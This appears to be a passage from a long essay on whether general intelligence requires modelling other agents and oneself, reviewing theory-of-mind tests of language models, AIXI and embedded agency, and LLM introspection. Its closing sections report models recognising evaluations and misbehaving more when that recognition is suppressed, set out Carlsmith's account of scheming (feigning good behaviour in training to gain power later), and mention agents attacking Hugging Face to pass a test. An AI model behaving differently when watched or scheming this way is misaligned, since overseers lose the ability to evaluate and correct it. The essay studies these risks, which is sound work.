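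Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most of the other 13 models, many of them small, made that choice only 20% to 30% of the time. They usually failed because the informed player did not account for its partner's ignorance. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini struggled unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew.

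The guessing and word games support the claim that general intelligence requires models of other agents, but mainly for unfamiliar situations and for cooperation without a shared plan. In many other games, a system can do well by using records of past play or an equilibrium strategy.

### Learning from what people write

Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a system trained to predict human text has to infer what its writers believe and intend. Suppose half the articles in a collection are by people who think a drug works and half by people who think it doesn't. A model that infers the writer's opinion from the opening sentence can predict the later verdicts almost perfectly, while one that ignores who is writing has to give each verdict a probability of 50%. Training therefore favours this inference.

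Andreas trained a small network on artificial texts by authors with different beliefs. It learned to continue a text in line with its author's beliefs, although the network as a whole had no consistent view. He also discussed a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, in which a network learned to predict Amazon reviews one character at a time. A single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and the researchers could make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing that unit's value.

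Tracking what Maxi believes about a cupboard is much harder than tracking a reviewer's mood, but models trained on text seem to do some of it too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used probes like those in the Othello experiment on two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. From the models' internal activity, the probes could read both the main character's belief and the true state of affairs. Altering the activity in the directions the probes had found changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks, including tasks not used to train the probes.

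Andreas's argument therefore seems sound for systems that learn from human text, which include today's most general AI systems. Building general intelligence this way seems to require some modelling of agents in practice. But the argument doesn't cover systems that learn in other ways. The program AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself, and a system trained only on telescope images would have no authors to infer.

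### Social animals and solitary ones

Intelligence may also have evolved to deal with other agents, an idea known as the social intelligence hypothesis. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested that apes are cleverer than finding food requires, and that their hardest problems come from living with other apes. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar found support for the hypothesis in the 1990s, when he showed that primates living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex (the brain's outer layer) relative to the rest of the brain.

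In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes. On social problems, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution, the children scored about 74% and both species of ape about 35%. Herrmann and colleagues proposed that children's special skill is learning from other people, and that this skill later gives them their advantage in other areas. Critics pointed out that humans ran the social tests, which may have favoured the children.

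Even if Herrmann and colleagues are right about how people acquire general intelligence, a machine might acquire it differently. A child learns multiplication from someone who notices what the child has misunderstood, but a program can learn from a file.

The evolutionary story is also in doubt. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size or other social measures. Fruit-eaters had brains about 25% larger than leaf-eaters, after adjusting for body size. Fruit is harder to find than leaves, and an animal benefits from remembering where and when it ripens. Octopuses suggest that intelligence doesn't require a social life. Most live alone and never meet their parents, yet they can learn to open jars and find their way through mazes. However, they are far from generally intelligent, and even a solitary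 octopus has to anticipate what crabs and sharks will do.

Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could make Dunbar's account unnecessary. Their proof uses simple choices in an environment with only one agent. An animal that had to get such choices right the first time, perhaps because a mistake would kill it, would need an accurate world model, which it could then also use for social reasoning. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it goes well beyond the theorem, which doesn't show which pressures shaped the brains of apes. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, but an animal can't directly observe another's beliefs. An animal with a good model of its physical surroundings wouldn't necessarily be able to work out what its neighbour had failed to notice.

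### Autism and what the tests measure

Some people do very well on intelligence tests and badly on tests of theory of mind. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave children a false-belief task with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children failed, while 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome passed, even though the autistic children had a higher average mental age.

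Baron-Cohen and colleagues later devised a harder test for adults, who had to choose the word that best described the expression in a photograph of someone's eyes. In 2001 they reported that 15 autistic men with an average IQ of 115 scored about 22 out of 36, compared with 26 for the general public. They had already described three exceptionally able autistic people, including a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. All three did poorly on the eyes test but had no trouble with tests of planning or everyday physics.

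These results seem to show that theory of mind can be impaired while intelligence is intact, but psychologists disagree about what the tests measure. Paul Bloom and Tamsin German argued in 2000 that children can fail the false-belief task for other reasons, such as difficulty following the story, and that theory of mind involves much more than understanding false beliefs. The eyes test depends partly on vocabulary. In 2019 Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau reviewed the evidence that autistic people lack a theory of mind and found that important results had often failed to replicate and that scores on different tests barely correlated.

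The sociologist Damian Milton, who is himself autistic, argued in 2012 that the misunderstanding goes both ways, since non-autistic people are often bad at reading autistic people. The evidence is mixed. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story along a chain. Chains made up entirely of autistic people or entirely of non-autistic people retained more details than mixed chains. A larger experiment in 2025 found no such difference.

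None of this shows that general intelligence can exist without any capacity to model agents. A mathematician who writes a proof for other people has to consider what they already know. But the evidence does suggest that someone can be outstanding in other fields while finding it hard to read people, and that there is more than one way to pass the tests. In 1995 Francesca Happé found that autistic children typically passed false-belief tasks once their verbal ability reached that of an average nine-year-old, while other children typically passed at the level of a four-year-old. Some of the autistic children may have used deliberate reasoning to work out what other children see at once. If so, a machine might not need a special faculty for modelling minds either.

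### What language models can do

No one designed language models to have a theory of mind, so their abilities show what general training can produce. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes an early experiment by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a wider range of tasks. According to Bakshi, it matched or beat people on most of them but did worse at recognising faux pas, like the remark about the present. Later analysis attributed this to GPT-4 answering too cautiously rather than failing to understand the stories.

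Small changes to a test's wording could expose serious weaknesses in language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Tomer Ullman, in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and the model has to say what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 answered the standard version correctly, probably because it had learned how such stories usually go, but when Ullman made the bag transparent, it failed to recognise that the person could see the popcorn.

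De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that newer models trained to reason at length handled reworded tasks better. They think these models have become more reliable at finding the right answer but have not acquired a new way of reasoning about minds.

Other tests involve beliefs about beliefs. "Amy thinks that Ben thinks the cake is in the fridge" is a second-order statement, with two layers of belief. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), Street, Siy and colleagues reported that GPT-4 performed about as well as adults overall and better than them on sixth-order tasks.

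However, a question with many layers can be easy. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watched someone move the cake and saw one another watching, each thinks that all the others think it is in its new place. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how many separate events someone would have to track to answer such questions. In one widely used test, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions depended on four separate events. The paper didn't check the questions used by Street and colleagues, but they also counted order by the number of layers in the question.

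You and colleagues then wrote questions in which every layer depends on a different event. They asked four leading models to answer without step-by-step instructions:

| Model | First order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 14.5% |

People did no better, scoring about 9% on fourth- and fifth-order questions together, though this was a small pilot in which they couldn't reread the stories. If people rarely manage four genuine layers of nested belief, general intelligence can't require it. You et al. improved performance with a simple scaffold in which the model listed who saw what and a short program then worked out the nested beliefs. With this scaffold, GPT-6 Sol scored 76% on fourth-order questions about written stories, compared with 42% when it reasoned step by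 step by itself.

### Knowing a belief and using it

A system can identify what someone believes and still fail to predict what they will do. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested this with stories like the one about the mouldy crisps, where the next question would be whether the shopper pays for the can or complains. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was right about what characters knew 99.4% of the time but right about what they would do only 28.9% of the time, much worse than guessing between two possible answers. Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised the second figure to 63.2%, which means that much of the problem was that the model failed to use what it could already work out.

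Conversely, a model can play well without tracking what its opponent believes. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play repeated hide-and-seek against programs whose "beliefs" the researchers could read exactly. Training a small model on good choices improved its play in several settings, but its estimates of the opponent's beliefs remained less accurate than answering 50% every time. In another test, GPT-5.4's estimates were also less accurate than this baseline when it had to infer the beliefs from past moves. When the researchers told it the beliefs, it made the best choice 96% of the time, up from 67%, though this was based on only 54 decisions.

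Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, found something similar in a game where an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. They asked three models to predict the employer's choice before making their own, and this improved all three models' results. But one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicted correctly less than half the time, which is worse than chance. Players who switched more often tended to earn more, so Gemini may have improved just by varying its choices.

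Sohail and colleagues have better evidence for GPT-5. They had it play a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths, as the players in Nagel's game did. People scored slightly worse against opponents that reasoned more deeply, but GPT-5 scored better, and its moves suggested that it was reasoning one step further than each opponent. The comparison put people at a disadvantage because they had three seconds to make each choice.

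GPT-5 can also change what characters believe, at least in a simple setting. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. To make Maxi wrong about where the chocolate is, for instance, a model would have to send him out before moving it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. But its results varied more than the humans' did when the same problem was set in a different place, such as a hotel instead of a military base.

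The best models clearly have some capacity to model other agents, though it is uneven and they don't always use it. The results can't show that general ability requires this capacity, because all these models learned from human text, which encouraged them to develop it.

### A brilliant physicist that can't model anyone

Suppose a system is better than any human at mathematics and physics but can't model agents at all. It couldn't negotiate, teach, investigate a crime or tell whether a pedestrian has seen a car coming. It would also struggle with parts of science, such as judging whether a rival laboratory has a motive to exaggerate. If general intelligence means doing a very wide range of tasks well, this system is a specialist. Someone could call it generally intelligent by leaving out tasks that involve other agents, but they would then be disagreeing only about which tasks count.

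It matters more why the system can't model agents. It may never have encountered any, in which case it lacks knowledge rather than capacity, like a person who has never heard Chinese. Some researchers propose keeping information about humans out of AI systems, which could produce a system like this. Its ignorance wouldn't count against its general intelligence as long as it could learn to predict people once it had suitable data.

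It would be strange if a system had years of records of human behaviour and still couldn't discover that people act on what they know. Physicists often explain what they see by something they can't see. In the 1840s, astronomers worked out where Neptune must be from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. A belief is a hidden cause of visible behaviour, so a system that can find hidden causes in general should be able to infer beliefs. The uneven results of language models show that the ability to infer beliefs doesn't automatically keep pace with a system's other abilities. Even so, a system that could never acquire it from any amount of evidence would have a serious gap in its ability to learn.

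In practice, general intelligence therefore seems to require the ability to learn to model other agents, but not prior knowledge of human psychology. A system that models the people around it will also have to track their beliefs about the system itself.

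## Modelling oneself

If a user asks a chatbot to phone a restaurant, the chatbot can correct the mistake only if it has some information about itself, in this case that it can't make phone calls. Information of this kind is a self-model if the system uses it. The term covers at least five different things:

| Self-model | What the information is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Body model | The shape and condition of one's body or tools | A driver knows that her lorry is 4.2 metres high |
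| Knowledge of abilities | Which tasks one can do | A swimmer knows that he can't cross the lake |
| Knowledge of what one knows | Whether one has the answer | A quiz player leaves the buzzer alone |
| Self-prediction | What one will do later | A man hides the biscuits because he knows he would eat them |
| Situational awareness | What one is and what situation one is in | A chatbot has the information that it is an AI system and that someone is testing it |

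A system can have some of these without the others. A self-parking car needs a model of its own length and turning circle, but it doesn't need information about who made it. Consciousness is a separate question from all five.

### A system inside its own world

The main argument that general intelligence requires a self-model is that a system is part of the world it has to predict. Suppose a delivery robot must predict whether a corridor will be clear at noon. If the robot will be parked there then, it will get the answer wrong unless its model of the building includes the robot. In *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, Chattopadhyay (2026) argues more generally that a good enough model of the world must also represent the system's own memory, uncertainty and actions.

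He also claims to prove that such self-simulation is necessary for high intelligence, which he defines as making rare but valid outcomes more likely than they would otherwise be. His theorem states that

I ≤ (α − 1) · Φ

- I is the proportional increase in the probability of the rare valid outcomes.
- α is the largest factor by which the system can raise the probability of an outcome it has identified.
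- Φ is the share of the rare valid outcomes that the system's internal simulation identifies correctly, weighted by how likely each was to begin with.

Suppose ten codes open a lock and a robot has identified one of them, so that Φ is 0.1. If it can make that code at most 1,000 times more likely than random typing would, then I is at most 999 × 0.1, or 99.9. To exceed that limit, the robot has to identify more codes.

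But the robot's simulation could be a list of codes that doesn't mention the robot. The paper assumes that the simulation must include the system, and the theorem shows only that it must be accurate about outcomes. Even the need for accuracy is partly assumed, because the theorem presupposes that a system can't raise the probability of outcomes its simulation has missed.

The corridor example is more convincing than the theorem, but it supports only the claim that a robot must represent itself when its own presence or later behaviour affects what it has to predict. To choose between left and right, the robot may need to know only what would happen after each turn, not which turn it will take.

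### An ideal agent with no self-model

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, rules out those that don't fit its experience so far, and gives more weight to the shorter programs that remain. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will also make the best choice at every later step. No agent scores higher than AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure, because AIXI maximises the same weighted sum that the measure calculates.

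No program can carry out AIXI's calculation, so nobody can build AIXI, and AIXI isn't among the programs it considers. It therefore can't consider the possibility that the world contains AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't in the game. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this player Alexei and contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she acts on. Her surroundings can change her, and she is too small to hold a complete model of them.

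Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't require a self-model, since an agent that can't represent itself gets the highest possible score. But their measure counts only environments that the agent acts on from outside, where nothing can damage its reasoning. It therefore leaves out many situations in which a self-model would be useful.

Suppose AIXI ran on a computer and controlled a robot in the same room. It could learn a model of the robot's body, because its calculation treats the robot's wheels as part of the environment. If a wheel broke, AIXI would learn that the command "forward" now makes the robot turn. But if the quickest route to a reward went past a magnet that would wipe the computer's memory, AIXI would evaluate the route as if it would go on making the best choices afterwards. It might guess from other evidence that the rewards would stop, but it couldn't learn this by trying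 the route, because the first attempt would wipe the computer's memory.

*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) lists AIXI's inability to modify itself among its unrealistic features, along with perfect memory and enormous computing resources. In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a much more realistic model, in which the agent is only a collection of bits in the computation that produces its world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

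### When such agents meet

Two AIXI agents would also be unable to represent each other. Such a learner is guaranteed to end up predicting well only if the hypotheses it considers include the truth, a condition called the grain of truth. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why we can't just add the missing hypothesis. If we add agent B to agent A's list of hypotheses, A's beliefs change, and its behaviour may change too. B's list then lacks the new version of A, and adding it may change B. The list therefore has to contain, from the start, agents that use the same list.

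Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) found a way to do this in *Reflective Oracles*. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use the same oracle, such as whether a given program will output 1 with probability above one half.

The oracle avoids an apparent paradox by answering at random when the probability it is asked about is exactly one half. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either answer, given with certainty, would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly one half and the random answer is allowed.

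*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) replaces AIXI's list of ordinary programs with programs that can use a reflective oracle. The resulting agents can consider worlds that contain agents like themselves. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach deserves more attention, partly because a computer could approximate such an oracle more and more closely given unlimited time. However, the agents still have unlimited computing power, so it's unclear how they would deal with changes to their own reasoning.

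Wyeth and Hutter also studied a simpler repair called joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions by the same method as its observations. They proved that if an adversary chooses the actions, joint AIXI may never learn even the extremely simple rule that each reward equals the action just taken (1 or 0). Rescaling its probabilities in a standard way solves the problem for environments that involve no chance. The failure may not matter in practice, because the agent chooses its own actions and nobody knows whether it would ever choose a sequence that causes it.

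Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, predicts its own future actions to reduce the computation needed for planning. With two possible actions at each step, there are about a million sequences of 20 actions, but Self-AIXI compares only two options: each possible next action, followed by the actions it predicts it would take afterwards. As Meulemans and colleagues describe, it eventually behaves like AIXI under certain assumptions. A self-model can therefore replace some planning, which makes it useful for any agent with limited computing power, even if an ideal agent could do without one.

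Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues combine them, so that each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. This matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, a game between two copies of the same program. Each copy gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

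An agent that treats its choice as separate from the other player's will defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Meulemans and colleagues' agents treat their own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose. If the other player makes the same choice with probability p, cooperating earns 3p points on average and defecting earns 5 − 4p. Cooperating is therefore better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. For copies of the same program, p is close to 100%.

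A self-model isn't enough to produce this result. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should treat its own choice as evidence in this way, and an agent with an equally good self-model could reject the reasoning and defect. A self-model can also mislead an agent. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent may take any departure from its usual behaviour as a sign that it lives in a bad universe, and so never try anything that would prove it wrong.

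Their agents aren't practical designs. No computer can run them, they must all use the same oracle, and the researchers leave open how an agent could safely modify its own goals or reasoning.

### Why a complete copy won't fit

No system can contain a complete, literal copy of itself along with anything else. For example, a 100-page book that reprinted all its own pages would have no room for a title page. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) make this point about programs in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, stating that a part of a finite text is shorter than the whole and so can't be identical to it.

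A program can nevertheless produce its own complete text by using a shorter description twice. An English instruction can do the same: *Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Someone who follows this instruction writes out the whole of it, although the quotation marks contain only about half. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved more generally that, for any computable procedure that takes a program's text as input, there is a program that behaves as if it had applied the procedure to its own text.

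A program can't predict its own behaviour by running a copy of itself, even if it has its own code. Suppose it needs ten steps to simulate one of its own steps. After a million steps, it has simulated only its first 100,000, and it falls further behind the longer it runs. To predict its behaviour, it needs a shortcut that necessarily leaves out some detail.

Complete self-knowledge might interfere with choosing. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and looks for proofs about what will follow from each choice. If it could prove that it will take the $5, then the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" would be true, because ordinary logic counts an "if" statement as true when its first half is false. The agent would compare $5 with nothing and take the $5, as it had proved. They show that one simple design of agent would find such a proof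 if it searched for long enough.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a system needs a full description of itself to modify itself completely, which means being able to write anything into any part of its code. Their proof assumes self-containment, meaning that nobody gives the system its own code, and directedness, meaning that the system works out each change itself instead of mutating at random.

Their proof considers the case where the system decides to change nothing. The new version must then match the old one symbol for symbol, so they conclude that the system must be able to produce all its own code. This doesn't follow if the system can edit its code in place, since it can then leave the code unchanged by doing nothing, and can change any part of it without being able to reproduce the whole.

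Self-containment is also a strong assumption, because an ordinary program can often read its own code from a file. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system given its code from outside doesn't need the special structure, but they don't regard such a system as fully autonomous. Even if the proof were repaired, the result would have little bearing on general intelligence, because people can't rewrite chosen connections in their own brains and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

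For most purposes, a system only has to represent the facts about itself that could affect its tasks. The lorry driver approaching a low bridge needs to know the height of her lorry, but not how the gearbox works. Similarly, Wentworth's surveyor only had to note what might affect a bet.

### Bodies and breakdowns

In 2006 Josh Bongard and colleagues showed that a model of its own body can help a robot walk and adapt to damage. Their four-legged robot started with no description of how its parts fitted together. It made a movement and compared its sensor readings with the predictions of several candidate models of its body. It then chose the movement that would best distinguish between the candidates. After 16 movements, it used the best model to work out a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised the model and found another way to walk.

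But a robot can also recover from damage without diagnosing it. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a library of about 13,000 ways of walking, computed in advance with a simulation of its undamaged body. When they damaged the robot, it tried a few promising options from the library, and within two minutes it had usually found one that worked. The library still came from a model of the robot's body, though the damage had made that model out of date and the robot never revised it.

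A system that only answers written questions doesn't seem to need a body model. It may still need to know which tools it has, but a scaffold can list them in the prompt.

### Knowing when to pass

Knowing what one knows matters even for a system without a body. Suppose a test awards 1 point for a right answer, deducts 2 for a wrong one, and gives 0 for passing. If a system knows the answers to half the questions but can't tell which half, it loses half a point on average for each question it answers. Its best strategy is to pass on everything and score zero. Any system that can expect a score above zero must therefore have some information about which questions it is likely to get right. That information is a small self-model, and it is provably necessary if the tasks include decisions like these, as tasks in medicine and engineering do.

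Language models have some knowledge of what they know. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better at estimating whether their own answers were right. In 2025 Javier Ferrando and colleagues found internal features that distinguish names a model knows about from names it doesn't. These features affect behaviour, as a self-model should: by changing their activity, the researchers could make a model decline to answer questions about famous people or invent facts about people who don't exist.

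Models seem worse at judging their own abilities. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2024 comparison in which models had a good grasp of their purpose but a much weaker grasp of what they could and couldn't do.

### Do language models have inside information?

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to answer questions about their own hypothetical behaviour, such as what the second letter of their reply to a certain prompt would be. They also trained each model to predict another model's behaviour from examples of that behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly about 49% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly about 32% of the time. This suggests that Llama had some information about itself that an outside observer lacked. The models did not do well on harder questions, such as those about longer pieces of writing.

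Later results are less favourable. Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) compared what 21 models reported about grammar with the probabilities the models gave to sentences. A model's reports matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Zhang and colleagues report that models can estimate their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are, but no better than they can estimate another model's. Song and colleagues argue that a system should count as introspecting only if it learns about itself more reliably or with less computation than an outsider could.

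This is a reasonable definition of introspection, but general intelligence could require self-prediction without requiring introspection. People often learn about themselves by observing their own behaviour, for example by noticing that they have missed the last three deadlines. A model that learned to predict itself from transcripts of its behaviour could use the predictions as well as a model that introspected.

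In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether models could describe habits they had learned in training. They trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always the riskier option, without describing this as risk-taking. When they asked the model to sum up its attitude to risk, it used words such as "bold". Models they had trained to write insecure code also described their code as insecure.

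These models correctly described their own tendencies, a general form of self-prediction, but the explanation may be simple. Atticus Wang and colleagues found in the same year that this type of training often has much the same effect as adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. A pattern associated with risk could make the model both choose risky options and describe itself with words like "bold". The description would then be accurate even if the model had not examined its own choices.

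In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tried to rule out such explanations by changing a model's internal activity during the conversation. He recorded the activity that goes with a concept, such as bread, and added it while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. In some trials it reported something unusual before producing any words related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own output.

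Ely Hahami and colleagues soon got the same 20% from a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. But the ability largely disappeared when they changed the form of the question, for instance by letting the model choose the concept from a list. The model was much better at judging how strong the injection was. It was right up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It may have been able to detect a disturbance without identifying its content.

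Training greatly improves detection. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa trained a model that detected about 95% of injections, including injections of concepts it hadn't met in training. But Zhang and colleagues note that their models still failed to resist the injections they detected. These experiments come closest to testing knowledge of what one knows, because detecting an injection and knowing what one knows both involve access to one's present state. They show that models can have such access, but without special training it fails four times out of five, so it can't be essential to everything else these models do.

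### Noticing a test

Situational awareness has grown quickly, though developers seldom try to produce it. In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues tested models on more than 13,000 questions about themselves and their circumstances. Even the best models scored far below the human baseline on some tasks, such as recognising their own writing.

A year later, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, far more often than earlier models. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026,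 the outside evaluator Apollo Research found so much awareness of testing that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment from its results.

These figures are hard to compare, because the tests differ and a model may detect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic also suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved more in some cases. This suggests that the model uses information about whether it is being tested, so that information counts as a self-model.

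The trend doesn't show that general ability requires situational awareness. More capable models might learn more about AI systems and tests simply because their training text includes many descriptions of them. A system that proves theorems gains nothing from knowing whether a proof is part of a test, but one that manages a company's email needs to know that its messages reach real people, who may believe them.

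### People who have lost part of their self-model

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards, Molaison could form almost no new memories of events. When psychologists examined him in 1955, he thought it was still March 1953 and gave his age as 27, though he was 29. He had lost much of his situational awareness, but his IQ was 112, which is above average and slightly higher than before the operation.

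Kent Cochrane, known in the research as K.C., suffered brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981. He couldn't remember a single event from his own life or imagine what he might do the next day, but he could still reason normally and play chess. His case bears mainly on self-prediction, because he still knew what sort of person he was. The accident had changed his personality, and the psychologist Endel Tulving found that Cochrane's ratings of his own character matched his mother's description of him after the accident rather than before it.

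Some people with damage to the right side of the brain don't realise that their left arm and leg are paralysed, a condition called anosognosia. It can occur without a general loss of intellectual ability, though such damage often lowers scores on tests that involve shapes and space. In 2004 Anthony Marcel and colleagues asked patients how well they could do tasks that need two hands. Many overestimated themselves, but some gave lower, more realistic answers when the examiner asked how well he could do the tasks if he were in their condition. These patients had lost an accurate model of their bodies and knowledge of their own abilities, but they still seemed to know what paralysis generally prevents people from doing.

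These cases show that someone can do well on an intelligence test when any one of these self-models is incomplete or inaccurate. They can't show that someone could do well with none of the five, because each patient kept some of them. Molaison, for example, still knew who he was, and patients who wrongly think they can walk may still know that they can't speak Chinese.

Intelligence tests also don't show the harm a poor self-model can do, because their questions are rarely about the person taking them. In daily life, Molaison needed care for the rest of his life, and a patient who tries to stand on a paralysed leg will fall. A system that has to do a very wide range of tasks without supervision will often need to know which tools work, when to ask for help, or what it will be able to do tomorrow. Such a system seems to need some self-model in practice, but the model can be partial, it needn't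 come from introspection, and people or a scaffold can supply much of it.

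## What the answer changes for AI safety

If people can supply much of a system's self-model, they can also decide not to. A system with no information about its own training can't plan around it, and a system without goals has no reason to plan anything. Leaving out an ingredient might therefore make a powerful system safer, provided the system can still do the work people want from it. Whether it can depends on what general intelligence requires:

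| What general intelligence requires | Can designers leave goals out? | What safety then depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Every ingredient, including goals inside the model | No | Which goals the system has, and how well people can oversee and stop it |
| Only a world model | Yes | Keeping goals out during training, and controlling how people use the answers |
| Goals, but only in the whole system | Out of the model, but not out of the scaffold | Choosing and inspecting the scaffold's goals, and checking that the model has no others |
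| Goals, but only because systems without them lose to competitors | Yes, at a price | Laws, subsidies or agreements that make the price bearable |

Even the answer in the top row leaves designers some choices. The agents that learned to collect coins had goals, but those goals didn't depend on how long the agents ran, so they gave the agents no reason to stay on. Designers can also limit what a system can do, for example by letting it draft payments but not send them.

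If a world model is enough for general intelligence, a predictor without goals is a realistic design. People could still use it to cause harm. For example, a poisoner could use it to find a lethal dose as accurately as a doctor could.

If the whole system needs goals but the model inside it doesn't, designers can keep the goals in the scaffold, where people can read and change them. But reading a goal isn't enough to predict which subgoals the system will adopt. OpenAI's agents were only trying to pass a test when they attacked Hugging Face. During training, the model may also have picked up goals that aren't in the scaffold.

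The kind of necessity matters too. If goals are necessary only by definition, then a predictor without them isn't generally intelligent, but that doesn't make it any less useful or dangerous. Much the same is true of intentionality in Searle's sense. A machine that designs a deadly virus does the same harm whether or not it understands what a virus is. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes a remark by Bostrom that whether a machine could have "true intentionality" seems irrelevant to his concerns about superintelligence.

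States that track things in the world are more relevant to safety because researchers can look for them. If a model has a state that tracks whether someone is about to shut it down, researchers might be able to find and change that state, as they did with the states that tracked discs in the Othello network.

### Which parts of scheming come free

An AI is scheming if it behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists three prerequisites for scheming. One involves the "episode", the period over which training pushes a model to get good results. An episode might be a single reply or a month's work.

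| Prerequisite | What it means | Does it come with general intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | The model has the information that it is in training, and what the training rewards | Probably, if it works with people and the internet |
| A goal beyond the episode | The model cares about what happens after the period that training rewards | No |
| A strategy for gaining power | The model concludes that doing well in training will bring power to itself or other AIs, and that this will serve its goal | The ability to think of it does, but the strategy may not work |

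Carlsmith expects situational awareness by default in systems that work on real tasks with live internet access, because it helps with the tasks and information about their situation is easy to find. To feign good intentions convincingly, a model also has to predict what its overseers want to see. A generally intelligent model seems able to learn this if it has data about people.

A model needs only ordinary planning to think of the strategy, but Carlsmith doubts that it would always work. He imagines someone who stacks bricks in a desert for a million years to earn a fortune for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting her brain to make her better at stacking. By the end, she may care more about bricks than about the charity. Training likewise keeps changing a schemer while it waits, so the schemer may lose the goal it was trying to protect.

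General intelligence gives less reason to expect goals that extend beyond the episode than to expect the other prerequisites. A system can follow an instruction for as long as a task lasts without caring about what happens afterwards. Carlsmith is unsure how often training would produce such goals by accident. Goals may have no time limit unless something imposes one, but training also works against goals that distract a model from the current episode.

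Suppose a model gets rewards for each day's bookkeeping but has come to want the company to grow over the next ten years. If it neglects the accounts to write a business plan, it loses reward, and training weakens the goal. With enough situational awareness, the model might work out that keeping perfect accounts protects the goal, because training would then have nothing to penalise. This is why Carlsmith suggests looking for such goals before models become situationally aware, by giving them tempting opportunities to act on those goals.

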